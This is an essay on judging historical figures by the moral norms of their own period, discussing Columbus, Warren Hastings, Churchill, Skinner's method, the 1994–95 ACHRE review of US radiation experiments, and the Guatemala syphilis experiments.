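A historian who reads only the law can miss the narrower rules that people lived by. British law treated every duellist who killed his opponent as a murderer, but Major Alexander Campbell, whom the authorities hanged in 1808, seems to have been punished mainly for fighting unfairly. He had killed a fellow officer in Ireland after hurrying him into a duel without seconds.

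Different contextualists need different items from this list. Temporal moral relativists need the dominant moral standards. They cannot infer these from law or practice alone, because lying has been common in societies that condemned it, and people can think that a legal act is wrong. They have to work out what people in the society generally approved of, mainly from the ideals those people professed and the behaviour they punished. For duelling, this produces both a Christian standard and a gentleman's standard, and relativism does not settle which was dominant.

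Fricker needs to know what moral thinking was routine, and therefore which ideas an ordinary person would have come across. For Rosen, the person's own beliefs matter most, so a duellist who sincerely thought he was doing right might have an excuse, but Hamilton's own statement would count against giving him one. Lea complains about trying people by a code unknown to them, so it is also important to establish which laws and orders they had been told about.

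### Choosing whose norms count

Even most Conservatives found Churchill's views on India "quite abhorrent" between 1929 and 1939, according to the historian John Charmley. The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper, cites Charmley in response to Churchill's defenders, who often say that everyone in the 1930s thought as he did about Indians. Churchill may have met the standards of a certain kind of Edwardian imperialist while falling short of his own party's.

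Class and sex make a similar difference. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that the law had once let husbands beat their wives in moderation, that people had begun to doubt this right in politer times, and that "the lower rank of people" still claimed it. He reports the views of polite men and poor men but not those of their wives. He may also have been unfair to the poor, since a couple of generations later villagers in parts of England were gathering outside wife-beaters' houses to bang pots and shout abuse.

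A person is easier to defend by the standards of a narrower group, as every slaveholder is by the standards of slaveholders. Anyone who picks a group therefore needs a reason other than its members' agreement with the accused. When the question is about blame, a sensible reason is that he could have heard the group's opinions. The group would then include his servants, his wife and his clergyman as well as his equals. Temporal relativists can't use this reason, because they need to identify the group whose standards made the act right or wrong, whether or not he ever heard its opinions.

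### What the sources leave out

The views of some groups are much easier to find than those of others. Many members of the Greek elite admired Sparta but, as ACOUP points out, ignored most of the people who lived there. A survey of Greek opinion based on surviving books would make Sparta look popular and would leave out nearly everyone who had to live under its rule.

Rules that nobody questions may also be missing from the record. In a story Cicero tells, the Athenian lawgiver Solon set no penalty for killing a parent because he thought no one would do it. Someone who had only Solon's laws might conclude that Athenians saw nothing wrong with it. Historians tend to find such rules by accident, in jokes, insults, or travellers' shocked accounts of foreigners who did things differently.

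A ban usually means that somebody was doing the banned thing, and a repeated ban suggests that many people were. In the 1760s the East India Company made its officials promise not to take valuable presents from Indians, and Parliament banned such presents again in 1773, so Company men were evidently still taking them. But the bans are equally good evidence that people in London disapproved, so defenders and critics of these officials can both cite them. Lawmakers also repeat old bans out of habit, so it helps to have records of people breaking the rule.

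Private doubt is the hardest thing to find. After Geneva burned Servetus in 1553, the scholar Sebastian Castellio used a false name to publish a book against executing heretics. His direct reply to Calvin, in which he wrote that to kill a man is not to defend a doctrine but to kill a man, was not printed until 1612. Other doubters presumably wrote nothing. People can also misjudge what their own neighbours think. The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans in 1968 tended to overestimate how many other white people favoured racial segregation. A historian who relied on their letters might repeat the mistake. But the mistake would matter to a blame relativist, because it is harder to question a practice when everyone else seems to accept it.

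### What Skinner's method can recover

Quentin Skinner, a British historian of political thought, developed a method that helps with part of this problem. Before him, scholars tended to read a fixed list of great books as contributions to one permanent debate, according to Times Higher Education's *How do we find out what he meant?*. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, Skinner (1969) denied that there are perennial problems and argued that readers have to find out how a writer meant his words to be taken.

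Skinner borrowed the main idea from the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and J. L. Austin. As he explains in *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts*, understanding a serious remark takes more than knowing what its words mean. If a policeman tells a skater that the ice over there is very thin, she has not understood him until she sees that he is warning her. Skinner wants historians likewise to ask what an author was doing in writing a book.

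Historians can find out which rules a past society professed by comparing a book with others of its time and type. Many Italian humanists had written advice books promising rulers that virtue would bring them glory. Machiavelli wrote in *The Prince* that a ruler must learn how not to be good, and Skinner concluded that he was attacking the humanists' commonplace. *The Prince* is therefore evidence of what other people professed, since Machiavelli had no reason to attack an opinion that nobody held. A reader who knew only his book might see just one cynic's advice. More generally, writers probably expected readers to agree with what they assumed without argument, and some readers to doubt what they argued for.

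Skinner also argued that words of praise can show which ideals had authority, even when the people using them did not believe in those ideals. Merchants in early modern England described their business in religious terms, such as "providence" for careful planning. Whether or not they were pious, they wanted the approval of people who valued piety, and they had to behave in ways that more or less fitted these terms. How far such ideals governed what people did is less clear, and Keane remarks in *More Theses on the Philosophy of History* that Skinner often speaks casually about the relationship between ideals and conduct.

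The method provides only limited evidence of what a whole society accepted. Machiavelli wrote for rulers and their advisers, so we can learn little from his book about what Florentine wool workers thought of lying. A writer's assumptions show what he expected his readers to accept, and he could be wrong. Some writers also disguised their opinions, and a historian usually needs other evidence to detect this.

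One of Skinner's rules limits what historians can say about what people meant by their actions. He holds that a historian cannot describe a person's action in terms that the person could not have understood as a description of it. A pope who sent a heretic to the stake did not think of it as murder, so a historian cannot say that he thought he was committing one. The rule leaves open whether he did commit murder, so defenders of historical figures cannot use it to show that Acton had no right to call it that.

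### Columbus and Bobadilla, 1500

The Spanish monarchs sent Francisco de Bobadilla to investigate Christopher Columbus. In 1500 Bobadilla arrested him on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola and shipped him back to Spain in chains. Historians had no copy of the testimony from the investigation until the twenty-first century. Notife's *Documentos sobre la conducta despótica de Colón* describes a 46-page text with testimony from 23 witnesses.

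Varela (2006) explains in *La vida en la colonia durante el virreinato colombino* that Bobadilla asked witnesses about three charges: whether Columbus had tried to resist the new governor by force, whether he let the Indians receive baptism, and how he and his brothers had administered justice. The witnesses also added complaints of their own. One said that in 1494, when food was short, Columbus had a dozen or so respectable men roped together by the neck and whipped through the streets because they had traded gold for bacon, bread and wine without his permission. Others said that he or his brothers hanged two men for selling food from the storehouse, and that his brother Bartolomé had a brothel-keeper's tongue cut out.

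In *Letter from Christopher Columbus to Doña Juana de Torres (1500)*, Columbus complains that people at court judge him as if he were a governor sent to Sicily or to some orderly town. "I ought to be judged as a Captain," he writes, since he had gone to conquer a warlike people in a land without towns. He was making a contextualist defence in his own lifetime, and the dispute was over which group to compare him with. Skinner's question is useful here because Columbus was trying to recover his position by writing to a woman with connections to the queen. The letter therefore shows which excuse he thought might work at court. It is also evidence that some people there rejected it.

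The inquiry's politics are a good reason for caution. Bobadilla was investigating a man whose job he was taking, and many of the colonists had quarrelled with Columbus over money or joined rebellions against him. In a 2020 submission to the City of Philadelphia, Bochetto dismisses the accusations as false claims by political rivals. Some witnesses certainly had motives to lie. Rodrigo Pérez, a dependant of Columbus, at first refused to obey Bobadilla and then became one of the most hostile witnesses, apparently to win the new governor's favour. But a hostile witness can still tell the truth, especially about a public whipping that much of the town would have seen. Even if witnesses exaggerated, they expected Bobadilla to be shocked that men were whipped for buying food. So Columbus's treatment of the settlers probably fell short of standards that they and the Crown shared.

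The testimony about the Indians reveals more about norms than about Columbus. Only Pérez accused him of ill-treating them. Varela doubts that the other colonists behaved any better, so they had little reason to raise the subject. Several complained about slavery, but mostly because Columbus was taking slaves they regarded as their own. One man said he had brought up two good-looking boys whom Columbus then took and sent to Castile. Another objected when Columbus seized more than three hundred Indians to sell, because they were under royal protection.

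Witnesses also reported that Columbus had punished Spaniards for hurting Indians. They said he had one man whipped for injuring an Indian who had helped him across a river. Varela thinks the witnesses may have said this to damage Columbus. Yet the monarchs had told him in 1493 to treat the islanders well and to punish anyone who did not. If she is right, the colonists were faulting Columbus for following his instructions.

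Settlers and Crown therefore professed different rules, at least about ordinary violence. The rules the Crown cared about are less clear. It never let Columbus govern again, but a later governor, Nicolás de Ovando, stayed in office for years after having 84 Indian chiefs hanged or burned in a reprisal in 1503. Local custom is no better as a defence. The colony was only a few years old, and Amadeo's *Cristóbal Colón y los inicios de la justicia en la isla Española* explains that the monarchs had let Columbus choose its officials. An appeal to the customs of Hispaniola would partly be an appeal to his own decisions. The witnesses Varela quotes are all colonists, so the testimony leaves out what the islanders thought, though she does say that many of those who refused to pay Columbus's tribute fled to the mountains.

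### Hastings, Burke and "geographical morality"

Warren Hastings governed Bengal for the East India Company from 1772 to 1785. The House of Commons impeached him in 1787, and the House of Lords tried him from 1788 to 1795. The main charges included extorting money from Chait Singh, the raja of Benares, and helping the ruler of Oudh take treasure from the Begums, the ruler's mother and grandmother.

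Hastings argued that the Company's rights over Benares came from the law and custom of the Mughal empire, and that no act of Parliament had defined them. He called the history of Asia "nothing more than precedents to prove the invariable exercise of arbitrary power." Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution, called this "geographical morality", the idea that duties depend on where a person is. He told the Lords that "the laws of morality are the same everywhere" and that bribery and extortion are therefore as wrong in India as in England.

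Burke also argued that Hastings was a British official, under orders from the Company and subject to Parliament, whatever Indian rulers did. He added that Hastings was wrong about Asia. Muslim rulers were subject to religious law, he said, and even the Ottoman sultan could not take a subject's life or property without a legal ruling. Burke offered to let Hastings choose which Asian law to answer to. His argument about Asia is contextualist, since it condemns Hastings by the standards Hastings had appealed to.

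Hastings and Burke disagreed about which norms count as a country's customs. Hastings pointed to what rulers did, and Burke to the laws they were supposed to obey. Burke was right that common abuses do not make a rule, but some of his evidence was poor. Goodman (2020), in *The Low Principles of Jurisprudence*, notes that the *Institutes* of the conqueror Timur, which Burke cited, were a seventeenth-century Mughal forgery. They are useless as evidence of how Timur ruled, although they may show what the forger thought a good ruler should profess. Hastings had less excuse for describing Asia as governed only by the will of its rulers. He knew that India had laws, because as governor he had commissioned a compilation of Hindu law.

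Goodman points out that Hastings defended his rule in India as politically expedient but insisted on strict common-law rules at his own trial, while Burke praised Indian law but wanted the Lords to set aside the technicalities of English law. People often choose the norm that helps their case, so historians should be wary of treating either side's description of local custom as neutral evidence.

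Hastings's own behaviour is better evidence of what he thought his superiors would accept. In 1780 he secretly took a large present from Chait Singh, then offered the money towards the Company's war expenses as if it were his own. He did not keep the money, but he would hardly have disguised its source if he had thought everyone in London approved of presents.

The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795. The Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay describes the verdict in *In the spring of 1795, Hastings is finally, anticlimactically, and overwhelmingly acquitted*. Only 29 peers voted, and just six found him guilty on the charges about Chait Singh and the Begums. A peer could have voted to acquit for many reasons other than accepting geographical morality, so the verdict doesn't show that the British ruling class accepted it. The Lords had decided to follow the ordinary courts' rules of evidence, which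 Macaulay thought made it impossible to convict anyone of things done years before and thousands of miles away. Some people felt that seven years on trial was punishment enough, or that Hastings's services to the empire outweighed his offences. A conviction would also have raised the awkward question of whether to give the money back.

The acquittal shows that a governor could do these things and escape punishment. Macaulay adds that the public generally approved of the verdict, which suggests that many people did not think Hastings's conduct disgraceful. But the public had been strongly against him when the trial began, and the Commons had thought the charges serious enough to impeach him. British opinion was divided, and it changed within a few years. According to Goodman, the historian P. J. Marshall thinks that Hastings was probably guilty on some charges but that the prosecution unfairly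 singled him out for practices widespread in British India. Their being common is a reason to blame other officials too, and perhaps to blame Hastings a little less, but it does not show that people in Britain or India thought the practices were right.

Indian opinion is harder to recover. Hastings's friends collected signed tributes to him from people in Bengal, and some claimed that Indians in Benares had built a temple to him. Macaulay gave the tributes little weight because he thought a British official could easily get people to sign one for even the most hated ruler. Burke said he could believe the temple existed, since people there also built shrines to the gods of smallpox and murder.

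### An order of questions

Anyone who wants to use the norms of a period for or against a particular person could take the questions in this order:

1. What exactly did the person do, and to whom? "He ruled harshly" is too vague to compare with any norm, but "he had men whipped for buying bacon" is not.
2. Is the argument about whether the act was wrong or whether the person was to blame? The first needs the dominant moral standards, and the second needs what this person knew, believed or could have learned.
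3. Whose norms are relevant, and why theirs? If the only reason is that they agreed with him, choose again.
4. What had he been told to do? Laws, orders and oaths are often the easiest norms to establish, though an American committee in the 1990s had to dig the rules for radiation experiments out of government archives.
5. What did people around him profess, and which of these ideals did they argue for rather than take for granted?
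6. How common was the act, and what happened to people who did it or refused to? A punishment may have been for something other than the act itself, as with Major Campbell's unfair duel.
7. What did the people on the receiving end say or do? If they left no words, they may have left some trace by running away, petitioning or rebelling.
8. Did he or others hide the act, give it a gentler name or express doubts in private?
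9. Who produced each piece of evidence, and what did they want from it?
10. Do the answers establish the norm that the argument needs? If they show only that the act was common or that nobody punished it, the defence still has a gap, and a critic who can show only that it was illegal has one too.

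## How a public committee judged the American radiation experiments of 1944 to 1974

In January 1994, President Bill Clinton appointed fourteen people to investigate experiments in which the American government had exposed people to radiation. A newspaper in Albuquerque had just reported that doctors working for the atomic bomb project injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium in the 1940s. Clinton wanted to know what had happened between 1944 and 1974, by what standards to judge it, and what to do about it. Their inquiry is probably the fullest attempt by any official body to work out how to judge the past.

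Thirteen members of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments were experts in fields such as medicine, bioethics, history and law, and one represented the public. Ruth Faden, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, chaired the committee. It had to decide whether the experiments met the ethical standards of their time and those of the 1990s, but its instructions did not cover what to conclude if the answers differed. The *ACHRE Report* (1995) calls this the problem of retrospective moral judgement and describes finding a framework for it as one of the members' most difficult tasks.

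### Finding the rules

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments first had to find out which rules had applied before the mid-1960s, and its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* explains that there was no quick way to do this. Staff searched hundreds of thousands of government documents, some still secret, and found traces of nearly 4,000 experiments. For most experiments, only fragments of the records survived, and some collections had disappeared altogether, so the committee concentrated on case studies.

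The committee found that officials had required consent much earlier than people had assumed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the bomb project's work in January 1947, and its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote two letters about consent that year. In April he wrote that doctors should give a patient experimental treatment only if they expected it might help the patient, and that two doctors should certify in writing that the patient had understood and agreed. In November he asked for written "informed consent" before anyone gave a patient a potentially harmful substance. This is the earliest known use of the phrase in an official document of this kind.

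In February 1953 the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, adopted the Nuremberg Code for research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. American judges had set out the code's ten principles in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors of crimes against humanity. The first principle is that the subject's voluntary consent is essential. Wilson's memorandum also required the consent to be in writing. But the Pentagon classified the memorandum top secret, even though doctors were supposed to follow it.

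To learn how doctors actually conducted research in the 1940s and 1950s, the staff interviewed eminent physicians for the Ethics Oral History Project. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Minutes of January 19-20, 1995* (1995) record the early results. American researchers seem to have known about the Nuremberg Code but did not think it applied to them. They told healthy volunteers more about the risks than sick patients. One researcher protested that ordinary doctors, too, were doing more and more to their patients without talking to them much. Outside the government's research hospital in Maryland, hardly anyone had the job of making sure researchers followed the rules.

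The members concluded that in those decades doctors commonly used patients in research without telling them. The interviews are good evidence of this, since the physicians had little reason to invent a practice that now looked bad. They are weaker evidence about whether people at the time thought the practice was right. A doctor who had experimented on patients himself had a motive to remember that everyone considered it normal, and few patients from the 1940s were there to contradict him.

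The members also agreed with their staff that other agencies should have followed the AEC's rules in radiation research, because the AEC sponsored most of it, advised the other agencies and shared many committee members with them. This judgement is reasonable for senior officials, who could easily have learned of the rules, but harsher on a doctor at a distant hospital who may never have been told about them.

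### Three standards and four excuses

The framework has three kinds of standard, and an excerpt in the American Academy of Health Physics' *Professional Ethics* (1996) sets them out. The first kind consists of six basic principles that the members thought applied to the past as well as the present:

1. Do not treat people as mere means to the ends of others.
2. Do not deceive others.
3. Do not inflict harm or the risk of harm.
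4. Promote welfare and prevent harm.
5. Treat people fairly and with equal respect.
6. Respect other people's self-determination.

Each has exceptions, because the principles can conflict, and the members thought that nobody could rank them in advance.

The second kind of standard is government policy at the time. The members argued that an agency effectively promises to make reasonable efforts to follow any policy it adopts, and that people who choose to work there take on part of the promise. The third is the professional ethics of the day. Society lets doctors regulate themselves, and in return they owe it to the public to follow the rules they have announced.

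A defender of the past could therefore accept two of the three standards, since they come from the period itself. But the Advisory Committee did not give all three equal authority. In a footnote to its findings, it wrote that it would not blame an official for failing to carry out a morally unsound rule, because the basic principles override the duties of the job. So an official in 1950 could not justify deceiving patients by producing an order to do so. The policies of the time mattered chiefly as further evidence against people, since an agency that had written a consent rule could hardly claim that it had never thought of consent.

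The members then separated whether an act was wrong from whether anyone was to blame for it. This makes them blame relativists, at least in part. Baker (1998), in *A Theory of International Bioethics*, quotes the four factors that they allowed to reduce blame:

- *Factual ignorance.* A doctor may not have known that a dose was dangerous.
- *Culturally induced moral ignorance.* Someone's upbringing may have kept him from seeing, for example, that people of another race deserve equal respect. This excuses him completely only if nobody could reasonably have expected him to overcome it.
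- *Changes in how people interpret a principle.* Doctors in 1945 and 1995 could both believe in respecting patients and disagree about what that required.
- *Unclear responsibility within an organisation.* If nobody had the job of checking for consent, it is harder to say who failed to do it.

The third factor mattered a good deal. In the 1940s, patients and society let doctors make many decisions that patients now make for themselves. According to the Advisory Committee, this authority allowed a doctor to put a patient into an experiment without asking, if the doctor honestly believed that it was in the patient's medical interest. The members thought that "even at the time" it did not extend to experiments that could not help the patient, although they also found that such experiments were common. They based this judgment on doctors' professed commitment to put their patients first, rather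 than on what doctors often did.

### The plutonium injections

Workers on the bomb project handled plutonium, and their doctors needed to know how much of it stayed in the workers' bodies. The Nuclear Museum explains that the experimenters wanted to estimate this from the workers' urine and faeces, so they had to measure how quickly people excreted a known dose. Between 1945 and 1947 they injected plutonium into eighteen patients at four places, none of whom could expect any medical benefit.

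The Advisory Committee examined what the patients at each site knew and what risks they faced. There was no reason to expect immediate illness, but plutonium could cause cancer ten or twenty years later.

| Place | Patients | What they seem to have been told | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1 | Nothing he agreed to, according to a doctor who claimed to have injected him | Probably small, but he was an apparently healthy man in his early fifties |
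| Rochester | 11 | Nothing | Most had serious chronic illnesses, but a few lived for more than twenty years |
| Chicago | 3 | That the substance was "not necessarily" for their benefit but might help others | None, because all were apparently dying |
| California | 3 | Perhaps nothing in some cases, and something misleading in others | Two lived long enough to be at risk |

The injections were wrong by the first standard. The experimenters deceived the patients and used them as mere means to other people's safety. Even the Chicago wording was misleading, because "not necessarily" suggests that the patients might benefit. The members accepted that the research had a good purpose and still helps to protect nuclear workers. But they saw no reason the experimenters could not have asked for volunteers, since people later wrote to the AEC offering themselves. Wartime secrecy might have required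 doctors not to name plutonium, but they could have kept that secret without letting patients think they were receiving treatment.

The members also rejected the argument that a dying patient had nothing to lose, since even a patient with a month to live can object to being used. They did give the experimenters credit for choosing patients who would not live long enough to develop cancer, and judged the injections worse where less care had been taken to do so.

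Fewer of the injections violated government policy, because most took place before the AEC had written its rules. The exception was that of Elmer Allen, a railway porter whom doctors in San Francisco injected in July 1947, three months after Carroll Wilson's first letter. Two doctors signed a note saying they had explained the experimental nature of the procedure and that he had agreed, which is roughly what the letter required. But the letter also required some expectation that the patient might benefit, and there was none. The members doubted that anyone had told Allen he was not expected to benefit, since his own doctor later heard that the follow-up studies concerned treatment Allen had received.

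Professional ethics is harder to apply. According to a 1946 letter, the California injections "were not divergent from the normal experimental method in the hospital." If common practice set the standard, the doctors met it. The committee members instead held them to the duty to act in a patient's interest, which their patients were relying on. This seems right, because patients would soon have left a doctor who told them he sometimes injected patients for other people's benefit.

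None of the four excuses helps the experimenters much. They were ignorant of some facts, and doctors in San Francisco did believe that one patient, a house painter named Albert Stevens, was dying of cancer when he had an ulcer. That partly excuses exposing him to a long-term risk, but not failing to ask him. Moral ignorance is a poor explanation too. At Rochester, in the same years, experimenters injected five patients with another radioactive element, polonium, and these patients are said to have volunteered after hearing about "the general problem". The committee could not reconcile this account with the rest of the evidence, but the account suggests that the experimenters there knew how to ask for consent. Changing ideas of consent might excuse a doctor who gave a short explanation and kept no record of it, but hardly one who gave no explanation. Unclear responsibility is the strongest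 of the four excuses, at least for junior doctors following instructions in a secret wartime project.

Officials' later conduct also counts against them. In 1947 the AEC decided to keep the injections secret, and the committee members found that it did so because it was worried about lawsuits and public opinion, not national security. Mark Goodman, writing for the American Physical Society, calls this secrecy perhaps the most powerful evidence that officials saw an ethical problem. It is certainly evidence that they expected other people to see one. In 1973, when the AEC wanted to examine the survivors and dig up some of the dead, its officials told relatives that this was to do with past medical treatment, a lie that the medical customs of 1945 can't excuse.

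The Committee concluded that the plutonium and uranium injections of the 1940s were unethical, though one member dissented from this reading of the evidence. It held the agencies, their responsible officials and the doctors "accountable for the moral wrongs that were done." The evidence is less complete for a later experiment in Boston, where doctors injected uranium into eleven patients with terminal conditions between 1953 and 1957. One of the investigators testified in 1995 that he used to tell patients everything he knew, but he cannot have told one man, who arrived unconscious after an accident and was never identified.

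### Whether to blame individuals

The Committee spent much of a two-day meeting in January 1995 discussing blame. Ruth Macklin, a philosopher, summed up the first day by saying that members agreed the past could be judged, but worried that they might blame the wrong people because they lacked evidence. So the main disagreement was not about relativism. Duncan Thomas, a biostatistician, compared the Committee to a grand jury, which decides only whether there is a case to answer. Philip Russell, a former army doctor, replied that the public would take its conclusions as final. Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer, thought that laying out all the facts might matter more than assigning blame.

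The next day, Thomas proposed that the committee first try to make the case against individuals, and blame organisations only if that failed. The committee then considered the doctors in Cincinnati who had given cancer patients whole-body radiation, partly to collect data for the military. Mary Ann Stevenson, a radiation oncologist, thought the review process had failed the patients, because some reviewers had objected at the time. Russell blamed bad administration, bad science and poor oversight, and thought it almost impossible to say whose fault was critical.

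Allen Buchanan, a philosopher who advised the Committee, urged its members not to let the responsibility of institutions obscure that of individuals. He said that officials should not be able to defend themselves by claiming that someone else in the chain of command ought to have dealt with the problem. But he accepted that the members might describe a wrong without saying who was culpable. According to Buchanan (1996), in *The Controversy over Retrospective Moral Judgment*, the members remained divided throughout their work over whether they could soundly judge individuals.

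Buchanan defended judging the past in another 1996 article, "Judging the Past". According to the summary in Queensborough Community College's *Human Experimentation*, he first rejects relativism by appealing to human rights. When people heard that Bosnian Serbs had killed Muslim prisoners, they thought that the prisoners had rights simply because they were human, and did not ask whether Serb culture allowed the killing. This argument will not persuade a relativist who doubts that such rights exist, but few of the experimenters' defenders were relativists of that kind.

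Buchanan then considers whether culturally induced ignorance excuses the doctors. Doctors in the 1940s might have shared a false belief that the experiments were safe, and so might not be to blame for the risk. He answers that the Committee found no such factual mistake, and that the plutonium patients would have been wronged even if the risk had been tiny, because nobody was trying to help them. He gives a similar answer to people who say that informed consent was not yet an accepted standard. The complaint about the injections does not depend on the modern doctrine, with its forms and lists of risks, because most of these patients apparently did not know they were in an experiment.

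This is a good answer for the plutonium cases because the wrong was simple. It would be less convincing against a doctor who told a patient most of what he knew but left out a risk that a modern consent form would mention.

Buchanan also thinks that people behave better if they expect someone to judge them later, so blaming individuals may help prevent future abuses. That is plausible for officials who care about their reputations, but the threat of blame deters people only if the records survive and someone eventually opens them. The experimenters of 1945 had reason to think that nobody outside the project would ever find out, and newspapers did not publish the patients' names for almost fifty years.

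Another philosopher, Beauchamp (1996), in *Looking Back and Judging Our Predecessors*, agreed that the Committee was right to hold people responsible after half a century, but complained that it did not follow its own framework. The members discussed wrongdoing at length and listed the conditions that could excuse people, but never worked out who was culpable and who had an excuse. He is right, because the verdict on the injections uses "accountable" for both a whole agency and an individual doctor, and does not distinguish the man who planned the experiment from the one who gave the injections. Beauchamp was much more critical of the University of California at San Francisco, whose own committee reached no significant judgement about wrongdoing or blame.

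The members held back from judging individuals partly for practical reasons. They had no power to try anyone, many of the doctors were dead, and they lacked the time and records to investigate each case. These reasons explain why the members did not judge most individuals, but not why they said so little about the few experimenters whose letters and plans had survived.

The members also disagreed about apologies because of the same shortage of evidence. They all agreed that doctors wrong someone by using him without consent, even if he comes to no physical harm. They also agreed that the government should apologise to the former pupils of the Fernald School in Massachusetts, an institution for children with intellectual disabilities, where researchers had put radioactive tracers in boys' breakfasts. But three members would not support recommending an apology to everyone in a similar position.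 Some feared that an apology to a few people would anger those it left out, and some pointed out that doctors had used many other patients without consent in research that didn't involve radiation. The majority answered that a person who deserves an apology should get one even if others who deserve it cannot prove their case. The majority's argument seems better, because withholding an apology from one victim does not help the others.

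### Baker's attack on timeless principles

Robert Baker, a philosopher at Union College, thought the whole framework rested on a mistake. The members had described their basic principles as ones that "all morally serious individuals accept". Baker calls this moral fundamentalism, the view that certain principles apply to every culture and period because every culture and period accepts them. He replies that not every culture and period does accept them. The German government had issued rules for human experiments in 1931, for example, but Nazi doctors did not apply them to Jews and others whom they regarded as less than human.

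Baker rejects the idea that the Nazis accepted the principles deep down, arguing that it is meaningless to say that people accept a principle they have never heard of, cannot understand or openly deny. No court would let a researcher claim that a patient had "agreed" to an experiment in that sense.

This is a fair objection to the Committee's wording. The claim is trivially true if "morally serious" just means "accepting these principles", and probably false otherwise. The members could have avoided the problem by saying that the principles are binding whether or not anyone accepts them. Baker grants that people who believe this can easily condemn slavery in any century. He thinks bioethicists avoid saying it because they want to agree on principles without having to agree on a philosophical theory, which is understandable in a committee of fourteen. The objection does little to help the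 plutonium doctors, who were not Nazis and had no rival morality that permitted deceiving patients.

Baker also argues that if cultural blindness can excuse American researchers, it must also excuse the Nazi doctors, since few cultures have tried harder to blind people to the humanity of others. The judges at Nuremberg convicted sixteen of these doctors and officials, and seven were hanged. A theory of blame that would have excused them fails at its only purpose, which is to identify who deserves blame.

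But the members accepted the excuse of ignorance only if nobody could reasonably have expected the person to overcome it, a condition Baker quotes. Most of the Nazi doctors had trained before Hitler came to power, in a profession that already had rules about consent, so it was reasonable to expect a good deal of them. The real weakness is that the members did not explain how to decide what is reasonable to expect, and philosophers who write about moral ignorance still disagree about this.

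Baker also exaggerates how much the Committee excused when he says that it found the wrongdoers blameless. The summary of its report calls government officials and investigators "blameworthy" for failing to protect people in research that could not benefit them, and "less blameworthy" only where there was reason to think that the research might help. Baker is more accurate when he says that the Committee blamed no individual researcher and asked only the government to apologise.

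His own proposal is to condemn the Nazi doctors because what they did is incompatible with the very idea of morality, and to treat most other rules of medical ethics as the result of negotiation. The implications for the plutonium injections are less clear. The injections were wrong, but calling them incompatible with morality itself would be an exaggeration, and the patients had no part in any negotiation.

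### The Guatemala experiments

In 2010 the historian Susan Reverby made public even worse experiments from the same period. Between 1946 and 1948, doctors from the US Public Health Service, led by John Cutler, deliberately exposed about 1,300 people in Guatemala to syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid without asking for their consent. The subjects included prisoners, soldiers, psychiatric patients and sex workers. President Obama apologised to Guatemala and asked his bioethics commission to investigate. The commission published its report, *"Ethically Impossible"*, in September 2011.

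The commission borrowed much of the earlier framework, including the distinction between wrongdoing and blame. It also kept the use of basic principles that it thought valid across time, but reduced them to three: to treat people fairly and with respect, not to use them as mere means, and not to expose them to harm without good reason.

The commission differed mainly in relying more heavily on what these particular doctors had known. In 1943 and 1944, Cutler and some of his colleagues had tried to infect prisoners in Terre Haute, Indiana, with gonorrhoea. They had used volunteers, explained the experiment to them and had them sign consent forms. In Guatemala they did none of this for most of their subjects, and their letters show that they were anxious to keep the work quiet. A colleague wrote to Cutler that the Surgeon General had said they could not do such an experiment in the United States.

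The commission therefore had little need to argue about cultural blindness. It concluded that the experiments violated the researchers' own understanding of medical ethics as well as modern standards, and that the people who approved, funded and carried them out were culpable to various degrees. Baker's objection does not apply here, because Cutler had accepted and followed the consent rule three years earlier. But the commission could make this argument only because Cutler had kept his papers. For most of the 4,000 radiation experiments, nobody knows what the doctors had told earlier patients, or even who the patients were.

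## Whether people who did great wrongs should still be honoured

Thomas Parran, the Surgeon General at the time of the Guatemala experiments, had done more than almost anyone to get Americans to talk about syphilis and treat it. He later became the first dean of the University of Pittsburgh's school of public health, which named a building after him. The university's trustees removed his name in 2018. They could do so without deciding how much blame he deserved, because an excuse only removes blame, and an honour requires more than the absence of blame. Most people would excuse a seventeenth-century surgeon for operating with a dirty saw, but they wouldn't name a hospital ward after him on that basis.

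Finding someone blameworthy doesn't settle whether they should be honoured either. Archer and Matheson point out that a man who pulls a stranger out of a burning building is still a hero even if he cheats a little on his taxes.

### Churchill and the different-time defence

In a 2002 television poll, British viewers voted Winston Churchill the greatest Briton. Archer and Matheson collect his admirers' replies to critics of such honours. The journalist Christopher Bucktin warned against presentism and wrote that Churchill's legacy should not suffer for "something we didn't even have a name for back then". Boris Johnson conceded that some of Churchill's opinions were unacceptable, but called him a hero who "fully deserves his memorial". Both men are defending an honour, so they need to show more than that Churchill was less to blame than his critics think.

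Bucktin is wrong about the name, since people were already using the word "racism" in the 1930s. People in 1943 also didn't need a new word to object to Churchill's conduct during the Bengal famine. He said the famine was the Bengalis' own fault for "breeding like rabbits", and Indian politicians demanded an inquiry into its causes. His harshest British critics were close colleagues. Churchill himself had chosen Lord Wavell, the Viceroy who called his attitude contemptuous. Leo Amery, the minister who compared his outlook to Hitler's, was a Conservative and a convinced imperialist who had known him since school. Historians still argue about how far Churchill caused the deaths, because Japan had cut off rice from Burma and ships were scarce. But that defence rests on the facts and would work equally well by today's standards.

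Archer and Matheson think blame relativism captures what people like Bucktin mean better than temporal relativism does, because it lets them admit that Churchill did wrong. But it does not justify a statue of him. A wrong counts against celebrating someone even if he was not to blame for it, and putting a man on banknotes is hard to reconcile with condemning what he did. The excuse is also weaker for a prime minister than for an ordinary citizen, because he helps to shape what his country regards as normal. Blame relativism also addresses only half of the public argument. Churchill's admirers weigh his wrongs against the defeat of Hitler, and a theory of excuses cannot determine how much that achievement counts.

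### Admiring people by the ideals of their time

Archer and Matheson therefore build a better argument for Churchill's admirers, using a view they call ideals relativism. On this view, the ideals by which people count as admirable depend partly on their time. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. To admire someone is to see him as living up to an ideal that we endorse, or coming close to it.
2. Each culture partly makes its own ideals, so the ideal of a heroic leader in the 1940s may have differed from ours.
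3. It is fitting to admire someone from another period if he lived up to an ideal of his own time and that ideal overlaps enough with our version of it.
4. Churchill lived up to the 1940s ideal of a heroic leader, which overlaps enough with ours.
5. Therefore, it is fitting to admire Churchill.

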